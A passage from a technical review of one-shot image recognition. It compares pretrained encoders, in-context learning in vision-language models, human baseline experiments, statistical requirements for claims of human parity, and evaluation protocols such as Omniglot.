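| FGVCAircraft | Aircraft models | 100 | 70.3% | 82.3% |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 397 | 77.9% | 83.8% |
| DTD | Textures | 47 | 73.6% | 82.3% |
| EuroSAT | Land use from satellites | 10 | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| UCF101 | Human actions | 101 | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Average | | | 87.1% | 91.4% |

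Most of PE-Core-L's 87.1% accuracy comes from zero-shot recognition. The model scores 83.8% from the class names alone, so one photograph per class adds only 3.3 percentage points. With older encoders, using a photograph could even lower accuracy. A plain classifier on CLIP's embeddings scores 45.8% from one image per class, while CLIP scores 65.1% from the names without any images.

Bensaid and colleagues also tested DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions, so it cannot use class names. It averaged 62.0% with one photograph per class, 78.9% with four and 86.2% with sixteen. The 62.0% is a better measure of what a system can learn from a single picture, but it may still be too high, because the encoder had probably already been trained on many images of the classes that were new to the classifier. The developers of the previous version, DINOv2, built its training set by searching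 the web for images similar to those in nine of these eleven datasets, among others. DINOv3's developers searched in a similar way but did not list the datasets.

The quality of the encoder matters most. Replacing CLIP with PE-Core-L while keeping the same classifier raised one-shot accuracy from 71.1% to 87.1%. Among encoders of similar size that use no names, average one-shot accuracy ranged from 12.1% for MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, to 62.0% for DINOv3. Changing the classifier made much less difference. When Bensaid and colleagues gave earlier adaptation methods the PE-Core-L embeddings, most scored within about six points of the group's own method with one example per class, and all scored within three points with sixteen. Making ten altered copies of each photograph, instead of one, added only 0.2 points in a one-shot comparison.

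The prototypical rule also works well with a large encoder. Assigning each query to the nearest class centre, with the class name included in the centre, got 85.5% at one shot. So large encoders mainly replaced training in episodes, which tried to learn a good embedding from a fairly small set of base classes. General pretraining on hundreds of millions of images gives a better embedding, and the same encoder works for birds, cars and satellite pictures. Updating the encoder on the new examples can still help a bit. It brought PE-Core-L to 88.3% at one shot, but it is much slower. With sixteen examples per class, training took 52 minutes per dataset instead of seconds.

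All this assumes that the encoder already separates the new class from its neighbours, because a simple classifier cannot recover a difference that the embedding has lost. The low scores on aircraft and textures probably reflect this limit. Kravets and colleagues' unlearning experiments are also evidence of it, since most few-shot methods built on CLIP performed far worse once CLIP had lost the test classes. The encoders beat the old methods on benchmarks full of familiar classes, so the size of their lead on really new ones is less certain.

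### An example in the prompt

With in-context learning, a vision-language model needs no separate classifier. It converts each image in the prompt into a series of vectors, which it processes along with the words. A mechanism called attention lets it use every earlier part of the prompt, including the example and its label, as it produces the answer. All the learning happens in these temporary calculations, so it is lost when the conversation ends.

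The method assumes that the model uses the example image. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model often relies on the text instead. The study gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, tasks in which the examples reveal a rule, such as which operation to apply to a blue number and a red one. The model scored 99.8% when the examples were written as text, 78.3% when they were images with an instruction that mentioned the two numbers, and 44.8% when they were images with a general instruction to look at the examples. It could see the numbers and learn from text examples, but it was bad at learning from image examples.

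Shabtay and colleagues made 23,578 visual puzzles in which no text states the rule, and training the same model on them raised its average over eleven tasks from 62.3% to 77.4%. On five of those tasks it reached 76.2%, about the same as the 76.1% scored by Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5. They also checked whether the models depended on the examples by removing or scrambling them. With two examples in the prompt, removing both lowered the original model's score by 25 points and the trained model's by 49. A tester can run a similar check by giving the platypus photograph the wrong label. If the answers barely change, the model was not learning from the labeled photograph.

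Models also fail when expectations from training override what an image shows. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures to contradict these expectations. Shown a peacock with three legs, for example, a model answers that it has two. Examples in the prompt corrected many of these errors. With sixteen examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on the edited pictures across five kinds of task, but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the model the answer format, the two gains should have been similar. Evidently the model could already detect the third leg, and the examples led it to use the picture when counting.

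Small models gained less, and shuffling the labels hardly affected them, which suggests that they used little of the information in the examples. Wang and colleagues also found that examples helped little where the visual skill was weak or missing. Like the frozen encoder, the prompt can bring out a distinction that the model is able to make, but it probably can't create one. A new species that looks almost exactly like a common one is a hard case because the model is biased toward the common species and may never have learned the difference.

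### Classes without a name, and "none of these"

To pass the platypus test, a method must also work when the class has a made-up name, which a fair tester may use. It must also handle photographs that do not show the class, since these make up most of a realistic search.

| Method | Class with no known name | Can answer "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| Siamese, matching and prototypical networks | Works as usual | With an added cut-off on distance |
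| Relation network | Works as usual | With a cut-off, since every class can score low |
| MAML | Works as usual | Only with an extra output trained for it |
| Bayesian program learning | Works, but only for handwriting | With a cut-off on probability |
| Frozen encoder and simple classifier | Works, with a large loss at one shot | With an added cut-off or extra class |
| Example in a prompt | Works if the model uses the image | Yes, but unreliably |

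The older methods lose nothing when class names are replaced with invented ones, because they treat a label only as a slot number. A frozen encoder loses the help from names that made up most of its one-shot score, and DINOv3's 62.0% gives an idea of what is left. Vision-language models can cope with invented labels. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.1% at attaching made-up names to pictures of ordinary objects before its extra training and 98.2% afterwards. As with any renaming, it may already have known the objects.

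A few example images can sometimes help a system recognise a class more than the class's name does. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, compared eight vision-language models, which got no example images, with a small image classifier trained on ten photographs per class. Over 220 classification datasets, the classifier scored 77.3%, while the best vision-language model scored 54.9% when choosing from a list of options. On plant species, the classifier scored 79.5%, while the vision-language models averaged 14.6% when they had to name the species without a list. Many of the species datasets contain closely related species or cultivars, some under abbreviated or coded names, and Ranario and colleagues attribute the difficulty to naming the plants rather than telling them apart.

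Rejecting a query is harder for nearly every method, because a softmax only compares the available classes. In the worked example, suppose an otter lands at (6, 1). Its squared distances are 16 to the platypus, 29 to the quoll and 37 to the echidna, and the formula gives "platypus" a probability above 99.99%. That is higher than the probability for the real platypus, even though the otter's squared distance from the prototype is 64 times as large. A cut-off on the distance itself would catch the mistake. But one photograph doesn't show how much platypus photographs vary, so the cut-off has to come from the base classes, for instance from the usual distance between two beaver photographs.

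In few-shot open-set recognition, as *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) defines it, an episode has a support set, queries from the same classes, and queries from other classes, which the system must detect. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) compares three ways of detecting them in videos of human actions. A system can reject a query when its best score is too low, compare it with an extra "garbage" class for everything else, or pass it to a separate small network that judges whether the match is genuine.

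A good encoder also makes it easier to reject images from unseen classes. CLIP-type models have no built-in way to do this, as *Beyond Retraining* (2025) points out, but their embeddings contain much of the necessary information. *Open Horizons* (2025) measures how often a system rates a picture from a known class as more familiar than one from an unknown class, where guessing would give 50%. Depending on the method used to score familiarity, a frozen CLIP encoder got 84% to 88% and the older ResNet-50 got 48% to 65%. Even a system that got 88% would produce many false alarms in a search where only one photograph in a thousand shows a platypus.

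Vision-language models can answer "none of these", but they often pick a wrong class instead. Ranario and colleagues left the correct class out of 30% of their multiple-choice questions and offered "None of the above". When the other options came from the same dataset, the eight models picked a wrong class in 32% to 60% of these questions, and five of them did so more often than they chose "None of the above". Less plausible options led most of the models to choose "None of the above" more often, even when the correct class was listed. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports similar results for questions about videos. Models mostly chose a listed answer even after being told that none might be right, and without that warning they almost never said that all the answers were wrong.

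## Measuring how well people learn from one example

A human baseline is the score a defined group of people gets on the machine's test under stated conditions. Different conditions can greatly change the score, as the best-known experiment on one-shot learning in children shows.

In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) introduced 19 three-year-olds to "chromium" as a name for olive green. A nursery teacher took each child aside, pointed out two objects, such as trays, that differed only in colour, and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Seven to ten days later, a researcher showed the child nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 picked olive, whereas blind guessing would have produced about two. But six of 20 children who had never heard the word also picked olive, probably because it was an odd colour that they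 had no name for. With groups this small, the difference between them could easily be chance.

Other measures gave somewhat better evidence. Eight of the children could reliably say which words were colours, and four of those accepted "chromium" while rejecting the made-up word "tearval". One child called olive "crum". Carey and Bartlett concluded that about half the children had picked up something from a single encounter, and called this quick, partial learning fast mapping. After two more encounters ten weeks later, only one child had learned the word completely, and eight had shown no sign of learning.

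*Beyond Fast Mapping* (Carey, 2011) describes an earlier pilot in which all fourteen children fetched the right tray when the teacher asked. The words "not the red one" were enough to tell them which tray the teacher meant. Counting correct trays would therefore have given a score of 100%, while counting complete learning would have given about 5%.

Children also need prior knowledge to learn a word quickly. Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Rice, who taught colour words to 11 children who knew none. The children took 85 trials on average to learn to say "red", and four of them still could not tell red from green after 1,000 trials. But among the children who learned "chromium", those who knew nine or more colour words had no clear advantage over those who knew a few.

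Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* reports that infants who were shown a single new object until they lost interest then treated objects with the same underlying skeleton as alike. Looking times can't show whether the infants had learned a category or merely noticed a resemblance.

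Psychologists also use "one-shot learning" for abilities that have little to do with the platypus test. One is recognising a badly degraded picture after seeing the clear original once, which involves learning a particular picture rather than a class of things. Another is working out causes. In *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain*, most of the adults who saw a new stimulus together with a new outcome judged that stimulus the most likely cause. Human scores from either kind of experiment can't serve as a baseline for recognising a new class.

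### Unfamiliar objects, flashed on a screen

The most detailed measurements of adults come from Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*. They sorted 128 strange, computer-generated 3D objects into 64 pairs. For each pair, a person completed 100 trials. In each trial, the person saw an image of one of the two objects for about 200 milliseconds, pressed F or J to say which it was, and learned whether the answer was right. No image appeared twice, and the background and the object's size, position and angle changed every time.

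People learning to tell two objects apart had to guess on the first trial, when they saw one image of one object for a fifth of a second. On the second trial they were right 65% of the time, although half the time the image showed the other object, which they had never seen. They reached 75% after about four images and 87% by the hundredth trial. On the hardest tenth of object pairs, they averaged only about 65% over the whole session.

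Lee and DiCarlo ran 2,408 models through the same trials. Each combined a frozen encoder with a simple classifier that adjusted after every answer. The best model averaged 88% over all 100 trials, and people averaged 82%. But over the first five trials, every model did worse than people. The same data can therefore support a claim that a model beat people or that people learn faster, depending on which trials are counted. The result also depends on which people are chosen, because five individuals averaged 92%, higher than the best model.

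In a separate experiment, closer to one-shot learning, people practised five times on a single image of each of two new objects. They then had to recognise versions altered in nine ways, each at four strengths. People were nearly perfect when the object was moved, rotated within the picture plane, or shown with a new background or contrast. They did worse as the changes in size and blur grew, or as the object turned to show a different side. The best models did worse than people on blur, noise, missing pixels and changes of size.

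In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, people who didn't know Korean briefly saw Korean letters. After one exposure, they could recognise a letter at other sizes, but only over a limited range of positions. The position result may not hold far beyond this set-up, because the letter's position changed by little more than 2 degrees of the visual field.

Anyone reusing these scores needs the details about participants in Lee and DiCarlo's *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, an earlier version of the paper. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid a bonus for every correct answer. Everyone first had to tell elephants from bears with at least 85% accuracy, then complete four warm-up tasks with other strange objects. In the 100-trial experiment, half the participants did 61 or more of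 the 64 tasks. These participants were attentive and well practised, probably more so than "a typical human" implies.

In the one-shot experiment, people also kept getting feedback during the test. By the last altered image, they had been shown the right answers for seven others, so only the first altered image strictly tested learning from one example.

Lee and DiCarlo corrected the one-shot scores for lapses of attention and memory. Twice in each session they showed one of the original training images again, on the assumption that an attentive person who remembered it would always be right. If people score *p*_catch on these catch trials, the share of trials on which they are just guessing is

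γ = 2 − 2*p*_catch

and their corrected score on the altered images is

*p*′ = (*p* − γ/2) / (1 − γ)

Suppose people get 95% of the catch trials and 86% of the altered images right. Then γ, the share of trials on which they lapse and guess, is 10%. Guessing accounts for 5 of the 86 points, and the other 81 come from the remaining 90% of trials, so the corrected score is 90%. The correction makes sense for studying vision because it removes errors unrelated to seeing, but it also raises the score a machine must match from 86% to 90%. Typical people lapse, so a tester should report both scores and decide beforehand which one to compare the machine with.

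The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* treats this work as one of two recent benchmarks of human one-shot and few-shot classification. The other is Omniglot, in which people look for a handwritten character among 20.

### Where people draw the boundary

In Lee and DiCarlo's experiments, every image showed one of two objects. Someone who has seen only one platypus has to make a harder decision about how different an animal can look and still be a platypus. Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2019) studied this decision in *One-shot categorization of novel object classes in humans*, using 500 people and 20 families of invented shapes.

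In *A dataset for evaluating one-shot categorization of novel object classes*, Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2020) created families of novel shapes, each made by varying the position, length, width and angle of a base shape's limbs. People saw a test shape surrounded by either one or 16 members of a family and answered yes or no to whether it belonged with them. The test shapes ranged in 25 steps from very close to the base shape to very far from it. Nobody judged the same family twice, except in two attention checks at the end, so that each family was new to the person judging it. Each person gave 20 answers, and the total works out at one answer for each of the 10,000 different displays.

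People's answers changed systematically with the number of examples and how varied they were. With 16 examples, two models predicted the answers without any tuning. One was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and the other compared over 100 measurements of shape. With one example, the models matched people only if the researchers weighted the features differently for each family. Morgenstern and colleagues infer that people given one example actively look for what is distinctive about it. *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin* adds that this may involve guessing how the object got its form.

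These answers can't serve as an accuracy baseline because the shapes move away from the base gradually, with no natural point at which "yes" becomes wrong. Any test that gives one example and asks an open-ended "does this belong?" has the same problem. This is one reason to use real species or manufactured objects, where someone other than the participants fixes the class.

People can also produce new examples, as Lake and colleagues stressed. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) showed people a single shape and had them draw new members of its class. They point out that in most studies people only compare candidates that the experimenters made.

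### Pet breeds that people half know

Many published comparisons use classes that people already partly know. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a small human study that measures how much this matters. Five people looked at each of 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs and chose one of 37 breeds, or "I don't know". They did this with zero, one and two example photographs per breed, and they could look back at the examples.

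| Examples per breed | Average accuracy | Accuracy when they gave a breed | Majority vote of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 69.7% | 57.0% |
| One | 75.7% | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| Two | 75.7% | 79.2% | 85.0% |

People were right 75.7% of the time after seeing a single example, but they were already right more than half the time without any examples. Guessing would give under 3%. The example added 22 points, so most of the one-shot score came from what people already knew. Reporting only that score would greatly overstate what people learn from one picture of a dog.

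Almost all of the improvement came on photographs that people had been unsure about. The two accuracy columns suggest that they answered "I don't know" for roughly 23% of the photographs without examples and only about 4% with one. CLIP scored 93.5% from the breed names alone, but it loses accuracy when a plain classifier uses one example per class instead of the names. The OpenAI researchers saw this difference between people and CLIP as a sign that people combine an example with what they already know much better than the few-shot methods of 2021 did.

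The majority vote raises the human score by 3 to 9 points. It also changes the conclusion about whether a second example helps, since that example added nearly five points to the vote but nothing to the average person's score. The average is the right figure for the platypus test, which is about a typical human, while a vote is a good measure of what people can do together. Five people per photograph is also very few, although they did well on attention checks and scored 94% on a simpler set of pictures.

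### Giving people and networks the same lessons

Human and machine learners usually differ in so many ways that it is hard to explain a gap in their performance. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) matched the training conditions as closely as they could. They used a computer simulation of growth and evolution to create three families of odd objects, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf. People and networks trained on the same 36 images, 12 per family, in six rounds. After each round, they were tested on 51 new images without feedback. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The six networks had already trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for an adult's experience.

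| Learner | Training images right | New images right | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.0% | 75.4% | 0.2 points |
| Three older networks | 92.3% | 74.6% | 10.7 to 23.2 points |
| Three newer networks | 96.3% | 83.1% | 4.8 to 25.6 points |

Huber and colleagues define the lag as the average difference between a learner's accuracy on the training images and on new images, over the rounds in which the learner was improving. People did about equally well on both from the start. The networks first learned the training images and only partly generalized to new ones. Yet the networks gained about as much accuracy on new images per training image as people did, so the researchers concluded that networks are not inherently less data-efficient than people.

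Lee and DiCarlo found that people learn faster than models, while Huber and colleagues found similar efficiency over hundreds of training trials, but the two experiments measured different stages of learning. Huber and colleagues gave their first test after 36 images. In Lee and DiCarlo's experiment, people had come close to their final accuracy after about six images, and the models had plenty of time to catch up later. People could therefore still have an advantage on the first few trials, which are the relevant ones for a claim about one-shot learning.

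The human score also comes from only seven people. Huber and colleagues tested twelve but left out one who started above chance and four who showed no clear improvement. Leaving out people who didn't learn was reasonable for studying how learning unfolds, but it raises the human baseline. The networks had a different advantage, because their scores come from their best round and the human score comes from the last. The researchers had also made the families easier to tell apart after people struggled in a pretest.

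### Setting the conditions

None of these experiments would provide a ready-made baseline for the platypus test, because their conditions differ too much from each other and from those of the milestone.

| Study | People | Labelled examples | Example in view during the test | Time to see each test image | Feedback during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and Bartlett | 19 children | One spoken mention | No | Not stated | Not stated |
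| Lee and DiCarlo, one-shot experiment | 170 online workers | One image per object, shown five times | No | 0.2 seconds | Yes |
| Morgenstern and colleagues | 500 online workers | 1 or 16 shapes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| CLIP's pet breeds | Five per photograph | 0, 1 or 2 photographs per breed | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Huber and colleagues | 12 volunteers, 7 analysed | 12 images per family, shown six times | No | 0.3 seconds | No |

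The time limit probably makes the biggest difference. Vision scientists flash images to study the brain's first, fast response. Someone looking through nature photos can take several seconds, zoom in and change their mind. Beating people who see each image for only 200 milliseconds is much easier than beating people who can take their time, so the platypus test should let people look for as long as they like, within reason.

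When people are tested on recognizing an animal from one labelled photograph, the photograph should stay on the screen while they answer. A model with the photograph in its prompt can use it for every answer, whereas people who have to remember it are also being tested on memory. Practice should use a different animal, and nobody should get feedback on the test images, since each correction adds another labelled example.

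Participants' pay should depend on accuracy, because people who earn the same however they answer have a reason to rush, and their mistakes make the machine look better. Huber and colleagues offered a $15 cafeteria voucher to anyone who got more than 70% right, and a can of mate tea to everyone else. Attention checks are also sensible, provided the tester sets the exclusion rule in advance and doesn't base it on how well people learn the new class.

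To find out what people already know, the tester can give a second group the same photographs and the class name, but no example. This is the human version of the name-only run for models. If the second group does nearly as well as the first, the class isn't new enough, and the tester should replace it before comparing people with machines.

### How many answers a claim of parity needs

Suppose people score 90% and the model 89%. The model may be as good as people, or it may be five points worse and have scored well by chance. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't settle this, because a small enough test will almost never detect one. To show parity, researchers need to set a margin (the largest shortfall that still counts as equal) and collect enough data to rule out anything worse.

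For two independent sets of answers, the usual approximate formula for the number needed on each side is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

where *p* is the accuracy of both sides and δ is the margin. The 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of passing a model that really is worse by the full margin. The 0.842 gives a model that is truly equal an 80% chance of passing. With an accuracy of 90% and a margin of three points, the calculation is 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0009, or about 1,240 answers from people and 1,240 from the model. The model then passes if its score is no more than about one point below the human score.

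| Accuracy of both | Margin of 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23,200 | 2,580 | 930 | 230 |
| 90% | 11,130 | 1,240 | 450 | 110 |
| 95% | 5,870 | 650 | 240 | 60 |

Huber and colleagues' final test produced 7 × 51 = 357 human answers, about 75% of them correct. The older networks scored within one percentage point of people, but showing that they match people to within three points would take about seven times as many answers. This estimate applies only if the model is truly as accurate as people. If it is one point worse, which the three-point margin allows, an 80% chance of passing requires about 2,900 answers each from people and the model.

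Using the same photographs for people and the model can reduce the number of photographs needed, because the comparison then depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If both score 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one is right on 18% of the photographs. If they tend to fail on the same ones, that share might be 10%, and about 690 photographs would be enough. Some overlap is likely, since the breeds that were hardest for CLIP also tended to be hardest for people.

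Clustering has the opposite effect. Answers from one person resemble each other, because some people are better at the task, and so do answers about one class. A common adjustment multiplies the number of answers by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. Suppose 20 people give 62 answers each, 1,240 in all, and ρ is 0.05. The factor is 4.05, so the answers are worth only about 306 independent ones. With five answers per person, the factor falls to 1.2, and about 300 people giving 1,490 answers would do. Running the model repeatedly on the same photographs doesn't help much either, since it adds no new photographs.

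A test also needs enough classes, and this requirement is harder to meet. Lee and DiCarlo's pairs of objects differed so much in difficulty that a test with only a few of them could have produced almost any accuracy from 65% to near-perfect. Testing people and the model on the same classes removes the variation that affects both equally, but some classes will be hard only for the model. A thousand photographs of one new species can show that the model matches people on that species. A claim about new animals in general requires dozens or hundreds of new species, with different example photographs for different participants so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually helpful picture.

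## Scoring a one-shot test, and how the protocol moves the score

Few researchers have dozens of newly discovered species to test with. Most take an existing labelled dataset, set some of its classes aside, and build hundreds of small episodes from those classes. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, set out the procedure that most of the field follows. For a 5-way 1-shot test it usually goes like this:

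1. Pick five of the set-aside classes at random.
2. Pick 16 images of each class at random. One becomes the labelled example and the other 15 become queries.
3. Give the system the five labelled examples and have it classify the 75 queries.
4. Record the share of queries it got right.
5. Put all the images back and repeat until there are *T* episodes. Many researchers run 600, and some run 10,000.
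6. Report the average accuracy over all episodes, with a 95% interval:

average ± 1.96 · σ / √*T*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the episode scores, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. If σ is 10 percentage points, 600 episodes give an interval of ±0.8 points and 10,000 episodes give ±0.2. Running more episodes takes only computing time, so researchers can make the interval almost as narrow as they like.

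Step 5 makes this precision partly an illusion. The test portion of one dataset of textures has only 840 images. In a 5-way 5-shot test, 600 episodes draw 60,000 images from it, so each image turns up about 70 times. The interval then describes how much the score would change with other episodes built from the same 840 images, and ignores how much it would change with new photographs. Lafargue and colleagues recalculated the intervals without using any image twice. These are their results for a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings:

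| Dataset | Test images | Usual interval | Interval without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | ±0.5 | ±4.5 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.9 | ±5.6 |
| Birds | 1,770 | ±0.3 | ±1.9 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | ±0.5 | ±0.9 |
| Quick drawings | 7.7 million | ±0.7 | ±0.4 |

The effect is reversed for the drawings because 7.7 million images provide far more than 600 episodes without reuse. On textures, DINO, an encoder trained without captions, is clearly ahead of CLIP with the usual intervals, by 83.3% to 79.6%. But the wider intervals overlap, so the test doesn't settle which is better.

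Comparing two systems on the same episodes takes fewer episodes than using separate ones would, for the same reason that it helps to give people and a model the same photographs. Lafargue and colleagues found that two systems' episode scores had a correlation of 0.675 on a dataset of traffic signs. If both systems have the same σ, a correlation that high cuts the number of episodes needed to about a third.

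### How many classes, and which ones

With *N* classes, guessing gets 1/*N* of the queries right on average. That is 20% in a 5-way test and 5% in a 20-way test. To compare the two, a reader can work out how far a score has moved from guessing towards perfection:

(accuracy − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

An accuracy of 60% is half of the way from chance to a perfect score in a 5-way test and 58% of the way in a 20-way test. Rescaling scores this way corrects for lucky guesses, but not for the main difference, which is that a query in a 20-way test can be mistaken for more wrong classes. On handwritten characters, the matching networks of Vinyals and colleagues scored 98.1% among five classes and 93.8% among twenty, so the error rate more than tripled. If every wrong character had the same independent chance of being chosen over the right one, 98.1% among five would become about 91% among twenty.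 The actual drop was smaller, probably because errors cluster, since a badly drawn query can resemble several wrong characters more than the right one.

The choice of classes can matter more than their number. Suppose an episode has a platypus, an echidna, a lorry, a teapot and a violin. A system that recognises the three objects perfectly but can't tell the two animals apart will score 80%. Matching networks did far worse on dog breeds than on random ImageNet classes. Vinyals and colleagues also tested an ordinary classifier that had trained on all the classes, including the dogs. It got about 99% on both tests, so the dog photographs themselves did not cause the lower score.

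Systems score higher when the test classes resemble the base classes. *Meta-Learning with Context-Agnostic Initialisations* (2020) sorted the 100 classes of a standard benchmark into 12 broad groups and split them so that no test class came from a group used in training. This made the test 8.7% harder on average across the methods compared.

Matching images by comparing raw pixels is very crude, so its score is a useful floor. Vinyals and colleagues got 41.7% this way on 5-way handwritten characters, about twice the guessing rate, but only 23.0% on small photographs. A score of 60% is therefore much more impressive on the photographs than on the characters.

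### Information beyond the one example

A system can be given only one labelled example per class and still receive a lot of other information about the test, often including the class names. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) therefore runs few-shot tests both with class names and with images only. With images only and one example per class, CLIP scored 43.4% and DINOv2 scored 59.6%.

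The effect of tuning on the score is easier to miss. Someone has to decide how fast and for how long the system adapts to the new examples. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that changing these settings moved the accuracy from around 20% to more than 60% in a single one-shot task with satellite images. Researchers often choose the settings with a large set of labelled images from the same dataset, which someone with one photograph of a platypus wouldn't have. The platypus milestone allows these images if they show other animals, but if they show the test classes, the system has had more than one example. Luo and colleagues avoid the choice by combining the predictions from a range of settings. This gave 70.7% accuracy on the satellite images, while individual settings averaged between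 42.5% and 71.0%.

The queries are another source of information. Most systems classify each query separately, but some examine all 75 together before answering, which is called transductive inference. If the unlabelled queries fall into five clumps, for example, the clumps can make an unusual labelled example less harmful. Papers still describe the result as one-shot because the system has only one label per class.

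The standard test also gives batch methods a hint that has nothing to do with the images, because every class has exactly 15 queries. If 20 queries look like platypuses and only ten look like echidnas, a system that assumes equal shares can move the five least certain platypuses across. Nobody sorting real nature photographs knows the proportions in advance. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, kept the 75 queries but let the share of each class vary at random. These are their one-shot results on miniImageNet, a set of small photographs, with the same type of network throughout:

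| Method | Queries classified | Equal shares | Random shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | One by one | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| PT-MAP | As a batch | 76.9% | 60.1% |
| TIM | As a batch | 71.8% | 67.3% |
| BD-CSPN | As a batch | 69.4% | 67.0% |

PT-MAP had the best published scores on several benchmarks at the time, but it always assumes equal shares. When the shares were unequal, it did worse than SimpleShot, a simple method that looks at one query at a time. The other two batch methods still beat SimpleShot by about four points, so seeing the queries together has some value. A method's name doesn't always show whether it uses the whole batch. MAML, best known for learning starting weights, usually adjusts to the batch's statistics, and it lost 3.8 points when the shares varied.

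If the machine may look through all the photographs before answering, the people it is compared with should be allowed to as well.

### Omniglot: human-level on which test?

The first prominent claim that a machine had matched people at one-shot learning came in 2015, with the Omniglot dataset. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the original test, a person or program sees one image of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 images. One person drew all 20, and they come from the same alphabet, so handwriting style doesn't help identify the match. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

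People were wrong at most 4.5% of the time, and Bayesian program learning (BPL), which explains each character as a sequence of pen strokes, was wrong 3.3% of the time. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes the two as comparable. It treats 4.5% as an upper limit on human error because people answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

Neural networks soon reported similar numbers, mostly on a different test. Vinyals and colleagues had drawn the 20 characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. They had also enlarged the background set, meaning the characters a system practises on beforehand, by turning every character through 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counting each rotation as a new class. Lake and colleagues put the error rates side by side and ran prototypical networks on the versions that nobody had tried:

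| System | One alphabet, 30 background alphabets | One alphabet, 5 background alphabets | One alphabet, 30 background alphabets plus rotations | Mixed alphabets, 40 background alphabets plus rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 4.5% | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
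| Matching networks | – | – | – | 6.2% |
| MAML | – | – | – | 4.2% |
| Attentive recurrent comparators | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Prototypical networks make fewer errors than people in the last column and about three times as many in the first. Someone who compared the 4.0% from one paper with the 4.5% from another would conclude that the machine had reached human level. The first and third columns show the effect of practice alone. The error fell from 13.7% to 6.0% when the network trained on nearly four times as many background characters, even though the added ones were only rotated copies.

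Attentive recurrent comparators, networks that look back and forth between two images, beat the human figure on characters from a single alphabet. They had been trained on 3,856 classes, including rotations, and on randomly stretched and shifted copies. Whether this result counts depends on how much training is allowed. The platypus milestone sets no limit, so it would permit this training. Lake and colleagues object that most people have learned only one or a few alphabets, and consider five background alphabets closer to human experience. With five, BPL hardly got worse, while prototypical networks were wrong almost a third of the time.

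BPL had its own advantages, though. It had a built-in theory of pen strokes and trained on recordings of people drawing the characters, while the networks trained only on the finished images. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are controversial, but they think people bring similar knowledge to the task, which is plausible for anyone who has learned to write.

Recognition is one of five tasks in the Omniglot challenge. The other four involve drawing, and human judges score them by trying to tell the machine's work from a person's. An accuracy of 50% means the judges can't tell the difference.

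| Task | How often judges identified BPL's work |
|---|---|
| Split a character into its pen strokes | 59% |
| Draw new examples of a character seen once | 52% |
| Invent characters that fit an unfamiliar alphabet | 49% |
| Invent characters freely | 51% |

For new examples of a character, only three of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. BPL therefore came close to human performance on all five tasks, with stroke-splitting the weakest. Yet in 2019 its designers considered the challenge unmet. They had hoped others would build a single model, closer to a neural network, that could do all five tasks at a human level, but no new algorithm had attempted all of them. Networks trained to classify couldn't do the other tasks, and those that could draw sometimes produced smeared strokes, or copies that were too varied or too alike. Nobody had tested these drawings on human judges, but Lake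 and colleagues doubted the drawings would pass.

The platypus milestone asks only for recognition, so a system that fails the full Omniglot challenge could still meet it.

Later work has gone back to the harder versions. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) combined neural networks with a program that draws strokes, and tested a single model on four of the five tasks, including recognition within one alphabet. Some of the model's drawings lacked the exact joins between strokes that BPL enforces by rule. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) returned to the original recognition test, on which BPL had until then held the record among systems trained without altered copies. It adds that most published work still used mixed alphabets.

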